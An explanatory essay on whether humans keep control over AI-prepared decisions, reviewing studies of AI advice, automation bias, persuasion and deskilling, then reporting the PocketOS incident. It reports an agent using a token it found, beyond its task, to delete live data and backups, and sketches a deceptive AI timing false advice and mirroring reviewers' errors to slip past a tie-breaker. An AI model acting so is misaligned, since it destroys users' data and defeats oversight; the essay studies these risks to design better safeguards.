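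Both analyses are slightly unfair to the combination because they compare it with whichever of the human or the AI scored higher in the experiment, and the higher score was sometimes due to luck. An agency, by contrast, has to choose between its engineer and its AI in advance. This difference could explain part of the combination's loss where the two scored nearly the same, but not much of it where one scored much higher.

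### Trials with clinicians

Doctors are a better comparison for the duty engineer than the online workers in many of these experiments. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Physicians with a language model scored a median of 76 per cent and those without one scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

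In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) found that advice helped much more. They randomly assigned 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult written cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5. Each participant could list three diagnoses, and the list included the right one in 37.2 per cent of cases without AI and 57.5 per cent with it. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1 per cent, so a doctor who copied its answers would have outscored both groups.

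Doctors in the AI group gave an answer before they saw GPT-5's suggestion. In 178 cases their first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right, and they corrected 85 of those answers. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The doctors were therefore much better at resisting bad advice than at recognising good advice.

People who were going to get AI advice gave a correct first answer in only 25.4 per cent of cases, compared with 37.2 per cent in the group without AI. They may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming, or the groups may have differed by chance. If they did try less hard, the AI's suggestions were partly making up for accuracy they had lost by expecting help.

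The way an AI gives its advice may narrow the gap. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians averaged 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first, 82 per cent when it went second, and 75 per cent with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, but the trial was too small to tell whether it was really better than the assisted clinicians.

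Other formats help less. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that a model's standard output raised physicians' accuracy in radiology by 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Training might also help. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a poorer country where physicians who had taken a course on using AI scored 71.4 per cent with a model's help and 42.6 per cent without it.

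Written cases probably overstate the AI's ability, because somebody has already picked out the relevant facts and each case has a single right diagnosis. A doctor has to find those facts by talking to the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* comes closer to ordinary practice. Physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three in 75 per cent of simulated consultations with AI help and 65 per cent without it. This result supports giving doctors AI advice, but it doesn't settle whether the AI should decide by itself.

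Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a 2026 review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine. The models beat people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. So an AI that beats specialists in tests may not beat them on a hospital ward. Similarly, a flood AI might do very well on past storms for which someone has already written down what the farmers needed, and much worse during a new storm, when nobody has written that down.

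Accuracy is harder to measure for judges who can override a risk score. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released. Researchers can ask volunteers to predict rearrest from old files, but a volunteer with a short description of an offender knows less than a judge and has less reason to be careful.

### How shared information can make advice harmful

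Amin and colleagues, whose model of a person counting the same evidence twice was described earlier, explain mathematically why good advice sometimes leads people to worse decisions. The benefit of advice equals the value of what the AI adds to the person's own knowledge, minus the harm from any mistakes the person makes in combining the two.

The first part can be large even if neither party is very useful alone. In one of their examples, one person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI, working from different evidence, each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If only one of them has examined the patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5 per cent, perhaps too low to justify treatment. If both flag it, the chance is 83.1 per cent.

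That calculation works only because their evidence is different. If both had read the same X-ray, the second flag would add little. Amin and colleagues call ignoring this overlap *correlation neglect*.

Their model measures information by its *precision*. If the precision is 2, the average squared error of an estimate is 1/2. Let *p* be the precision of what everyone knows in advance, *h* the precision of the engineer's evidence and *a* the precision of the AI's. Let λ be the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. The average squared errors are then

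engineer alone: 1/(*p* + *h*)

AI alone: 1/(*p* + *a*)

engineer with advice: 1/(*p* + *h* + *a*) + 2λ*a*/(*p* + *h* + *a*)²

The last term is the penalty for overlap. It disappears when λ is zero.

Suppose the engineer has 50 rain gauge readings, and general knowledge of the river is as informative as another 50, so *p* and *h* both equal 1. Suppose also that she has already seen 60 per cent of the readings the AI uses.

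| Readings the AI has | Engineer alone | AI alone | Advised engineer who counts shared readings twice | Advised engineer who allows for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 75 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

When the AI has 10 readings, its advice makes her decisions slightly worse, because she already has six of them and any fault in those six now counts twice. When it has 50, she decides better with its advice than either of them would alone. When it has 75, she still does better than she would without advice, but the agency would do better to let the AI decide.

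Amin and colleagues give general thresholds for these changes. If less than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with the engineer's, its advice always helps her. If more than half overlaps, the advice helps only when *a* is greater than (*p* + *h*)(2λ - 1), which is 0.4 here, or 20 readings. In this example, the AI does better alone once it has more than about 60 readings. With an overlap above 75 per cent, the advised engineer could never do better than both the AI alone and the engineer alone, however good the AI was.

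The best case for keeping the engineer is in the last column of the table. An engineer who allowed for the overlap would always do at least as well as the AI, because she could use everything it told her plus her own knowledge.

Buying a better AI wouldn't necessarily reduce the overlap. If it draws more readings from the same pool, she will still have seen about the same share of them. The agency might do better to connect the AI to a source she doesn't have, such as satellite images, or to train it to predict what engineers tend to miss.

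The paper is purely theoretical and assumes that the engineer knows how accurate the AI is. It cites an experiment in which AI predictions sometimes made radiologists' diagnoses worse. But the kidney doctors seem to have had a different problem, since they did not adopt half of the correct suggestions that contradicted them. Warning such doctors about double counting might lead them to reject even more good advice.

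### Separate judgments and a tie-breaker

An agency can have an engineer and the AI answer the same question without seeing each other's answers, so that the engineer doesn't have to judge the AI's advice. If they agree, the agency acts on that answer. If they disagree, a second engineer who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tie-breaker method with ordinary advice in 10 existing datasets, which contained 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. The tie-breaker method was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

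When the AI was right and disagreed with the people it was advising, they switched to its answer only 34 per cent of the time, while the independent tie-breaker sided with it 71 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong, the tie-breaker did worse, rejecting its answer in 47 per cent of disagreements, compared with 80 per cent for advised people. But the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases, so using the tie-breaker gained more correct decisions than it lost.

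Sixteen of the conditions also included explanations of the AI's answers. The tie-breaker method still did better in 11 of these and worse in three. All three were in the study of fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51 per cent of the time, which is so close to chance that they could add little as tie-breakers.

The method needs a second person in roughly 20 to 49 per cent of cases. An agency could assign its best engineer to this role, and she would see only the disputed cases. But Berger and colleagues tested the method by pairing answers that people had already given separately, not by using it on live cases, and the rearrest predictions came from laypeople, not judges. On live cases, a second engineer might guess what the AI had said, or defer to a colleague she admires.

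To see where the gain comes from, suppose the agency faces 10,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to release water before midnight. Suppose also that the AI is right 85 per cent of the time, each engineer is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent.

- The first engineer and the AI are both right 6,800 times, and the agency acts on their answer.
- The engineer is right and the AI wrong 1,200 times. The second engineer chooses correctly in 80 per cent of these, or 960.
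- The engineer is wrong and the AI right 1,700 times. The second engineer chooses correctly in 1,360 of these.

The total is 9,120 right answers, or 91.2 per cent. Suppose that one engineer sees the AI's advice, accepts it 95 per cent of the time when it is right and corrects it 30 per cent of the time when it is wrong. She gets 8,075 plus 450 right, which is 8,525, or 85.25 per cent. That is only 25 more than the 8,500 the AI would have got right alone.

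An engineer who behaved like the average advised person in the 10 datasets would do worse. If she kept her answer whenever the AI agreed with it, she would get 6,800 + 960 + 578 = 8,338 right, so the agency would do better using the AI alone.

### When people and AI make the same mistakes

The 91.2 per cent depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. In practice, a storm that confuses the AI may well confuse both engineers too. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, give a formula that allows for this:

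accuracy = *r* × *m*₁ + *r* × (1 - *m*₁) × *s*₁ + (1 - *r*) × *m*₀ × *s*₀

Here *r* is the first engineer's accuracy. The AI's accuracy is *m*₁ when she is right and *m*₀ when she is wrong, and the second engineer's is *s*₁ and *s*₀ in the same two cases. If errors are independent, *m*₁ equals *m*₀ and *s*₁ equals *s*₀. The more often the AI and the second engineer share the first engineer's mistakes, the further *m*₀ and *s*₀ fall.

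*Cohen's kappa* measures the strength of this link. It is 0 if two decision-makers agree no more often than their accuracy alone would predict and 1 if they always agree. With a kappa of 0.4 between the first engineer and each of the others, the AI is right 92.25 per cent of the time when she is right but only 56 per cent when she is wrong. The second engineer is right 88 per cent of the time when she is right and 48 per cent when she is wrong. Overall, the AI is still right 85 per cent of the time and the second engineer 80 per cent.

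| Kappa | Questions that need a tie-breaker | First engineer and AI both wrong | Accuracy of the tie-breaker method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,900 | 300 | 91.2% |
| 0.2 | 2,320 | 590 | 87.6% |
| 0.4 | 1,740 | 880 | 84.6% |

At 0.4, the method is slightly worse than the AI alone. The second engineer never sees the 880 questions on which the first engineer and the AI made the same mistake, and on the disputed questions she does see, she tends to make the same errors as the first engineer. The agency could reduce these shared errors by choosing a second engineer with different training or by giving the AI different data.

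Real datasets resemble the lower rows of the table more than the top one. In the six that Berger and colleagues tested, the method beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human decisions. But it did worse than the AI alone in all six, even where the AI was only slightly more accurate than a single person.

An agency that requires human approval can therefore get more accurate decisions from separate judgments than from ordinary advice, if it can afford the second engineer. Those decisions may still be less accurate than the AI's alone. In that case, the agency would need a reason other than accuracy to require approval, such as keeping someone accountable.

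### Disasters, conflicting values and deliberate deception

These studies mostly give every mistake the same weight. Suppose keeping the engineer leads to 200 extra small errors in 10,000 decisions, and each error wastes $5,000 worth of water, for a total of $1 million. If she also prevents one dam failure that would have cost $300 million, the agency should keep her, even though doing so lowers the accuracy score.

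Experiments of this size would probably miss such an event. The 10 datasets in *Beyond AI advice* contain 3,220 different cases, so a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases has only about a 28 per cent chance of appearing in them at all. It also isn't clear that the engineer would be any better at preventing it. A person with years of experience might notice that something is badly wrong, or she might do no better than the AI in a storm unlike any she has seen.

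The studies also need cases with a known right answer. A biopsy can show whether a mole was cancer, and police records show whether someone was rearrested, but no record shows whether the farmers' August water was worth more than a dry campsite. Even the rearrest studies leave out the judge's hardest question: how great a risk of rearrest justifies keeping someone in jail.

Finally, it is encouraging that the kidney doctors lost only one of 69 right answers with GPT-5's advice, but the wrong advice in these studies was unintentional. A deceptive AI could save its false advice for cases where a doctor was least sure, and support it with the kind of evidence she usually trusts.

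Separate judgments would give some protection, since the AI couldn't argue with anyone before they answered. But an AI that could predict the first engineer's mistakes could give the same wrong answers. In the invented example, she is wrong in 2,000 of 10,000 cases. If the AI matched her wrong answer each time, the second engineer would never hear about those cases.

A better trial would randomly assign the same set of storms to four arrangements: an engineer alone, the AI alone, an engineer with AI advice, and an engineer and the AI judging separately, with a tie-breaker. The engineers would work in a simulator so that researchers could include dam failures, faulty gauges and false recommendations written to persuade. The trial would last at least a year, to test whether engineers who rely on advice lose skill. To reliably distinguish 85 per cent accuracy from 87, each arrangement would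 need about 4,700 independent decisions, and more if each engineer made many of them.

The researchers would score each arrangement by the damage it caused as well as the number of right answers, using weights the towns, farmers and anglers had agreed on beforehand.

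## Does the person still control a decision that AI has prepared?

An engineer and her AI may choose better releases together than either would alone, but their score doesn't reveal which of them is choosing.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

Companies had this problem long before AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. But if the subordinate knows much more and their aims don't conflict too much, the boss does best to approve the subordinate's proposal, because she might choose something worse. The subordinate then has real authority. One of the paper's examples is an outside examiner who first sees a thesis when it is finished, and by then has time only to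 accept it.

In their model, the two consider several projects that look alike until somebody investigates. At least one would be very bad for her, so she won't pick one blindly. She learns which project is best with probability E, and he learns with probability e. If she is informed, she chooses her favourite project, worth B. If only he is informed, she approves his favourite, which on average is worth a fraction α of B to her. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is

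E × B + (1 - E) × e × α × B - g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of her own investigation.

Suppose the best release is worth 10 to the flood agency, the AI finds its preferred release 95 per cent of the time, and that release is worth 9 on average. The engineer has time to work out the best release herself on one night in five. The agency's rules give her the decision every night, but she has real authority on only 20 per cent of nights. The AI has it on 76 per cent, and on the other 4 per cent neither has worked out which release to choose.

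If she checked half the nights instead of one in five, the agency's payoff would rise from 8.84 to about 9.28, a gain of only 5 per cent, not counting her extra effort. If the AI's preferred release were worth 5 instead of 9, the same extra checking would add more than three times as much. So the better the AI is, the less reason she has to check it, even if she is perfectly rational. The danger is that her effort depends on how good she thinks the AI is. If a software update makes its advice much worse and she doesn't notice, she will still check only one night in five.

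Aghion and Tirole argue that a boss can benefit from giving up some control, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. A flood AI presumably runs its simulations whether or not the engineer overrules it, so the agency loses control and gains little of that benefit.

### Trust in a machine that is usually right

People may also trust the machine too much, which is called automation bias. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* distinguishes between following wrong advice and failing to act because no advice appeared. The engineer might open the gates because the AI wrongly recommended it, or ignore a rising lake because the AI raised no alarm.

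A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

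Those errors were scattered among good suggestions. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether people notice when a whole system deteriorates. They asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. The researchers set the AI's recommendations by hand so that 90 per cent were right for the first ten sounds, 60 per cent for the next ten, 50 per cent for the third ten and none for the last ten.

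When the AI was 90 per cent accurate, the physicians averaged 81.5 per cent, so copying its answers would have given them a higher score. In the second and third blocks, they scored higher than the AI but lower than physicians working without it. In the last block, the AI gave the wrong one of two possible labels for every sound. The physicians scored 58.3 per cent, so they must have followed the AI about 42 per cent of the time. As an extra clue that something was broken, the picture of the heartbeat on their screens in that block came from a different recording. Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and 18 did so when the researchers asked about changes.

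Half the physicians had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their classification. Designers often recommend this step to make people think for themselves. The step didn't improve accuracy overall, and in the last block these physicians scored 52.1 per cent, compared with 64.6 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first.

The physicians' first answers stayed about as accurate throughout the experiment, but their confidence in those answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96 per cent led physicians to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI. That would explain why forming a view first did not protect them, as they gave up views that were often correct.

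The heart-sound study is limited because more than a third of its "physicians" were final-year medical students, each block had only ten sounds, and few real systems fail so completely in one sitting. In other experiments, people tended to keep their own answers. Kidney specialists who answered before seeing GPT-5's suggestion almost never abandoned a correct diagnosis, and people in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed mostly kept their answers even when the AI was right. Whether a reviewer defers to the AI probably depends on how sure she is of her own skill. The heart-sound participants rated their ability with a stethoscope at only 3 out of 5.

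### Surrender, deadlines and heavy workloads

Someone who has no answer of her own is in an even weaker position. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it *cognitive surrender* when a person adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny, as if it were their own judgement. They distinguish this from using a calculator, where the person hands over one step but still directs the reasoning.

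In three experiments with 1,372 people, researchers set puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this type, people might have to work out the price of a lid when a bucket and lid cost $11 together and the bucket costs $10 more than the lid. Many people answer $1, but the lid costs 50 cents. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or the tempting one.

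In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. People with access to it got 71.0 per cent right when it was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They were also more confident (77 per cent compared with 65), even though about half the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about 80 per cent of the time. That figure probably overstates its influence, since many would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. The drop from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm, because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random.

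In the second experiment, a 30-second limit reduced accuracy without AI from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the limit reduced accuracy from 80.0 to 71.3 per cent when the chatbot was right, and from 20.4 to 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. A deadline is therefore a poor reason to take the AI away, because hurried people with correct advice did far better than unhurried people without AI. However, hurried people with wrong advice usually answered incorrectly.

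A heavy workload has a similar effect to a deadline. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload, complex tasks and lack of time as conditions that make automation bias more likely. Aghion and Tirole predict the same effect without assuming any bias, because a boss who supervises too many activities can't investigate each one. An engineer with an hour to review six recommendations has ten minutes for each, which might be enough to compare the forecast with the gauges. With 60 recommendations she has one minute for each, and will probably check only whether the figure looks normal.

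### Choices that the machine has framed

An engineer who has plenty of time and doesn't trust the AI too much may still lose control of a decision if the AI chooses what she sees. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate chooses which projects to report on. A flood AI does the same whenever it selects which storms to display, ranks the schedules and marks one as "recommended".

Suppose the AI compares two schedules across 100 simulated storms. The cautious schedule costs the towns $1 million in every storm. The bold one costs $200,000 in 97 storms and $20 million in the other three. The bold schedule averages $794,000, so an AI that ranks by average cost puts it first. To keep the screen readable, the AI displays ten of the storms, chosen at random. There is a 73 per cent chance that none of the three $20 million storms is among them. If none is, the engineer sees that the bold schedule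 costs a fifth as much as the cautious one in every storm on her screen, and she approves it.

She could check every figure on the screen and find no mistakes, but a ranking by average cost and a display with room for ten storms determined the decision. A programmer may have chosen both for convenience years earlier, without asking whether the towns would accept a small chance of a $20 million flood.

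We can learn little about this way of losing control from the experiments on heart sounds and puzzles, because participants had the whole recording or puzzle and, if skilled enough, could have found the right answer without the AI. The engineer can't find the right answer if the evidence she needs is in the 90 storms that the AI left out.

### Deliberate persuasion

The AI in these examples has no aim of its own for the engineer. An AI that tried to change her mind would also have the persuasive advantages that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured in four experiments with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again.

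AI persuaded people more effectively than ordinary volunteers, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and elite debaters, including four world champions. In the first experiment, it moved people 6.0 points further than the debaters did. After the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, the gap was still 4.1 points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

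The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made it write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people changed their views than the number of accurate claims. People could barely tell which persuaders were making false claims.

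This matters for an engineer who thinks she would spot a dishonest argument, but the experiments differ from her job. The researchers told the AI to persuade, so they measured how well it could persuade, not how often it would try. The participants were giving opinions on policy and had no equivalent of the gauge on the dam wall, which could contradict a false claim. The effect also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later.

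The fading of an AI's persuasive effect is less reassuring when a decision can't wait. If an AI persuades the engineer to open the gates tonight, the effect only has to last until she gives the order. The study also found an immediate effect on behaviour. When participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers who knew the charity well.

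### Loss of skill and of dependence on people

Control can also decline over years. An engineer who no longer plans releases herself will take longer to check a release plan, so she will check fewer. Berger and colleagues call this a paradox because AI advice preserves people's right to the final say but can erode their ability to use it well.

The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), which studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths that may become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found such a growth 28.4 per cent of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop, but it suggests that skills may fade within months.

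In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the worry from individual skill to whole institutions. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and pass on ideas. If AI does more of this, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI ever seizes power. Changes in one area can also speed up changes in another. For example, firms that earn money from AI can spend it on lobbying for rules that favour them.

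Suppose the flood agency once needed 12 engineers to run the dam. If the board ordered them to hold back water to sell in August, despite the danger to a campsite, they could refuse together, and the board would have to listen. Once the AI does the planning, the agency needs only one engineer to sign the plans. She has the same formal right to refuse, but the board can replace her by the next morning.

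This argument identifies a form of control that no rule about final decisions protects. The argument is harder to test than automation bias. Dependence on workers also isn't the only thing that keeps institutions responsive. Norway's government earns a great deal from oil, which takes few people to produce, yet its citizens still vote governments out. Laws, courts and elections could partly replace dependence on workers, but people would have to strengthen them while they still had the influence to do so.

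### Remedies and what they can fix

Official guidance mostly relies on the reviewer. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone uses them. The evidence on heart sounds and mammograms suggests that clinicians need considerable support in this role.

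One kind of support is an independent source of information, such as a gauge the AI can't alter or a conventional model of the reservoir, which lets the engineer check a figure without relying on the AI's account of it. Her own earlier judgement can also serve, if the agency uses it. In the heart-sound study, physicians could overwrite a correct first answer after seeing the AI's. The tie-breaker method prevents this. These checks do little against framing unless someone other than the AI also chooses which storms to show. The agency could require every screen to show the three worst storms, and let the board decide whether to rank schedules by average cost or by worst case.

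More time helps only if reviewers use it to check. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent for other participants, and accepted slightly more of its correct ones, but they still followed most of the wrong advice. Feedback from real floods is slow and rare, so the agency would need a simulator to provide it quickly and often.

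The agency could limit the AI to a short explanation to make it less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that this would remove its advantage over skilled human persuaders, but an AI as persuasive as a coached debating champion could still change an engineer's mind. A 50-word limit might also cut the warning she most needed. It may be safer to let the AI write at length and have separate software check each number against the gauges before she reads it.

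*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) proposes testing whether reviewers are paying attention by planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many they catch. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Without planted errors, an agency may learn almost nothing from experience. If the AI is badly wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, there is a 67 per cent chance that an engineer who has approved 400 in a row has never seen a serious error.

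The errors the agency plants must never reach the gates, so the system has to reveal each one as soon as the engineer has answered. They should resemble the AI's real mistakes, because an engineer who catches a release of 9,000 cubic metres a second may still miss one of 90 that should have been 60. They should also be rare, since an engineer who expects an error every hour will be more alert than usual. An engineer who rejects everything will catch every planted error, so the agency must also count how many good recommendations she blocks. It could then compare both rates with the break-even point for her veto.

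Finally, she needs a real power to refuse. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the uninformed boss approves partly because the alternatives might be disastrous. The engineer is in the same position if her only choices are the AI's figure and a guess. A cautious standard release, worked out in advance, would give her a safe alternative. She also needs to know that her managers will judge a refusal by what she could see at the time. If they investigate every refusal that turns out badly but never investigate an approval that turns out badly, she will learn to approve.

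Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, doubt that people can reliably catch a dependable machine's errors after the fact, and propose deciding in advance which parts of the work must stay under human authority. The law professor Nicholson Price draws nearly the opposite conclusion for medicine. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he wants regulators to test how AI performs with minimal clinician supervision, and experts to audit random samples once it is in use. His approach makes sense where regulators can measure accuracy well and errors are fairly small. It suits the dam less, because one bad release could do enormous damage before an auditor checked it.

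### Measuring whether reviewers still decide

The most direct test is to change the recommendation while keeping the evidence the same. Suppose the agency runs a simulator exercise in which all its engineers see the same lake and forecast, but the AI recommends that half of them release 50 cubic metres a second and the other half 200. If the first group orders 80 on average and the second 170, the orders differ by 90 when the recommendations differ by 150, so the recommendation has a weight of 60 per cent.

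Giving the AI's advice a weight of 60 per cent isn't bad in itself, because good advice should influence a decision. The agency should therefore repeat the exercise with a gauge reading that clearly contradicts the AI. If the weight falls to 10 per cent, the engineers are using the gauge and still control the decision. If it stays at 60, they are trusting the AI regardless of the evidence. The agency could also test framing by showing two groups different selections from the same 100 storms.

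| What to measure | How to measure it | What would be a bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the recommendation | Vary the AI's figure in exercises while keeping the evidence the same | The weight stays high when a gauge contradicts the AI |
| Errors caught | Plant rare, realistic errors among sound recommendations | Reviewers miss most errors, or block many sound recommendations |
| Early disagreement | Record the engineer's own figure before she sees the AI's | Disagreements become more common, but final releases still match the AI |
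| Unaided skill | Run regular exercises without the AI | Scores fall from year to year |
| Cost of refusing | Compare the time, paperwork and consequences of refusing and approving | Approval takes one click and refusal takes an hour |

Early disagreement between physicians and the failing AI in the heart-sound study could have exposed the failure. Suppose physicians are right 80 per cent of the time on their own and their errors are independent of the AI's. They would disagree with an AI that is 90 per cent accurate on 26 per cent of cases, and with one that is 60 per cent accurate on 44 per cent. A physician who sees ten patients would see disagreements rise from two or three to four or five, which could easily be chance. A hospital that pooled 240 cases would see them rise from about 62 to 106, which is very unlikely to be chance. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that hospitals and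 developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect such failures.

The agency should decide before testing what it will do about a bad result. If its engineers follow the AI whatever the gauges show, and training doesn't change that, the AI is making the decisions. Even if engineers still sign off on every release, the agency would then need the safeguards it would want for an AI that operates the gates by itself, such as fixed limits on each release.

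## What recorded failures show about write access

Many software developers let AI agents change live data without reviewing each step. Some have publicly described how an agent destroyed that data, and their accounts show which safeguards were missing. One of the fullest comes from PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, customers and payments.

### The PocketOS deletion

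On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent (the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine job in PocketOS's *staging environment*, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes what the agent did when its login details didn't match.

The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, the storage that holds a database, at the hosting company Railway. Doing so required a *token*, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it allowed any action in the account, including deleting live data. The agent sent Railway a single command containing the token and the volume's identification code, and nine seconds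 later the volume and the live database it held were gone.

Crane writes that Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so the same command removed them. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and he spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

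### Where the founder and the host disagree

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms the command and the over-broad token, and agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete a database.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane says every Railway token gave full control and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says Railway already offered tokens limited to one project or environment, though he admits that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Those limits restrict where a token works, but Crane also wanted limits on what it can do. A token for changing the live site's web address needs access to the live project, so even a project token might have been able to delete the live volume. Least privilege would require a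 token that could only edit web addresses.

Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the customer's AI had been "granted" a token with full permissions (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*), but Crane and Abdelwahab say the agent found the token. An organisation that lists only the permissions it deliberately gave an agent will therefore underestimate what the agent can do.

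Crane's account of the lost data differs from the others mainly because he wrote it first. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he reported that Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible. On Sunday he announced that the data was back. Abdelwahab says Railway recovered all of it, and explains that the company keeps off-site "disaster backups" but the agent's command had made the backups look unavailable on customers' screens. Crane and Cooper both told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Crane wrote in his first post that he alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion and got a reply, so the 30 minutes must be counted from a later conversation.

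Other customers could not count on such a rescue. Eleven days earlier, antjanlaban (2026) had asked Railway for help in *Postgress volume lost* after deleting the wrong volume with the same type of command. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and didn't mention disaster backups. Perhaps no usable copy existed, or perhaps nobody looked for one. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, which may have helped him.

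It's also unclear how much the agent's instructions covered. Crane says he had set explicit safety rules. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken, but the one it quoted on destructive actions forbids destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code. Read literally, that rule doesn't cover a command sent to Railway. The agent also cited a rule never to guess, which is hard to apply when the agent has treated its guess as fact. Because the model wrote this reply after the event, when asked, the reply may not explain what caused the deletion.

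### Which safeguard would have stopped it

Giving the agent a read-only account wouldn't have been enough, because it used a token that nobody had given it. The restriction would have had to cover every credential the agent could reach. Crane couldn't have made that token read-only either, because it was for adding web addresses, which requires write access.

PocketOS had a staging environment, but the agent working there could open a file containing a token for the live system. Separating the two systems would have worked if the separation had extended to credentials. Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through a Railway service that offers a fixed set of tools and leaves no tokens on the user's machine. An agent that can also run its own commands could still use any other token it found, so his claim that the service makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

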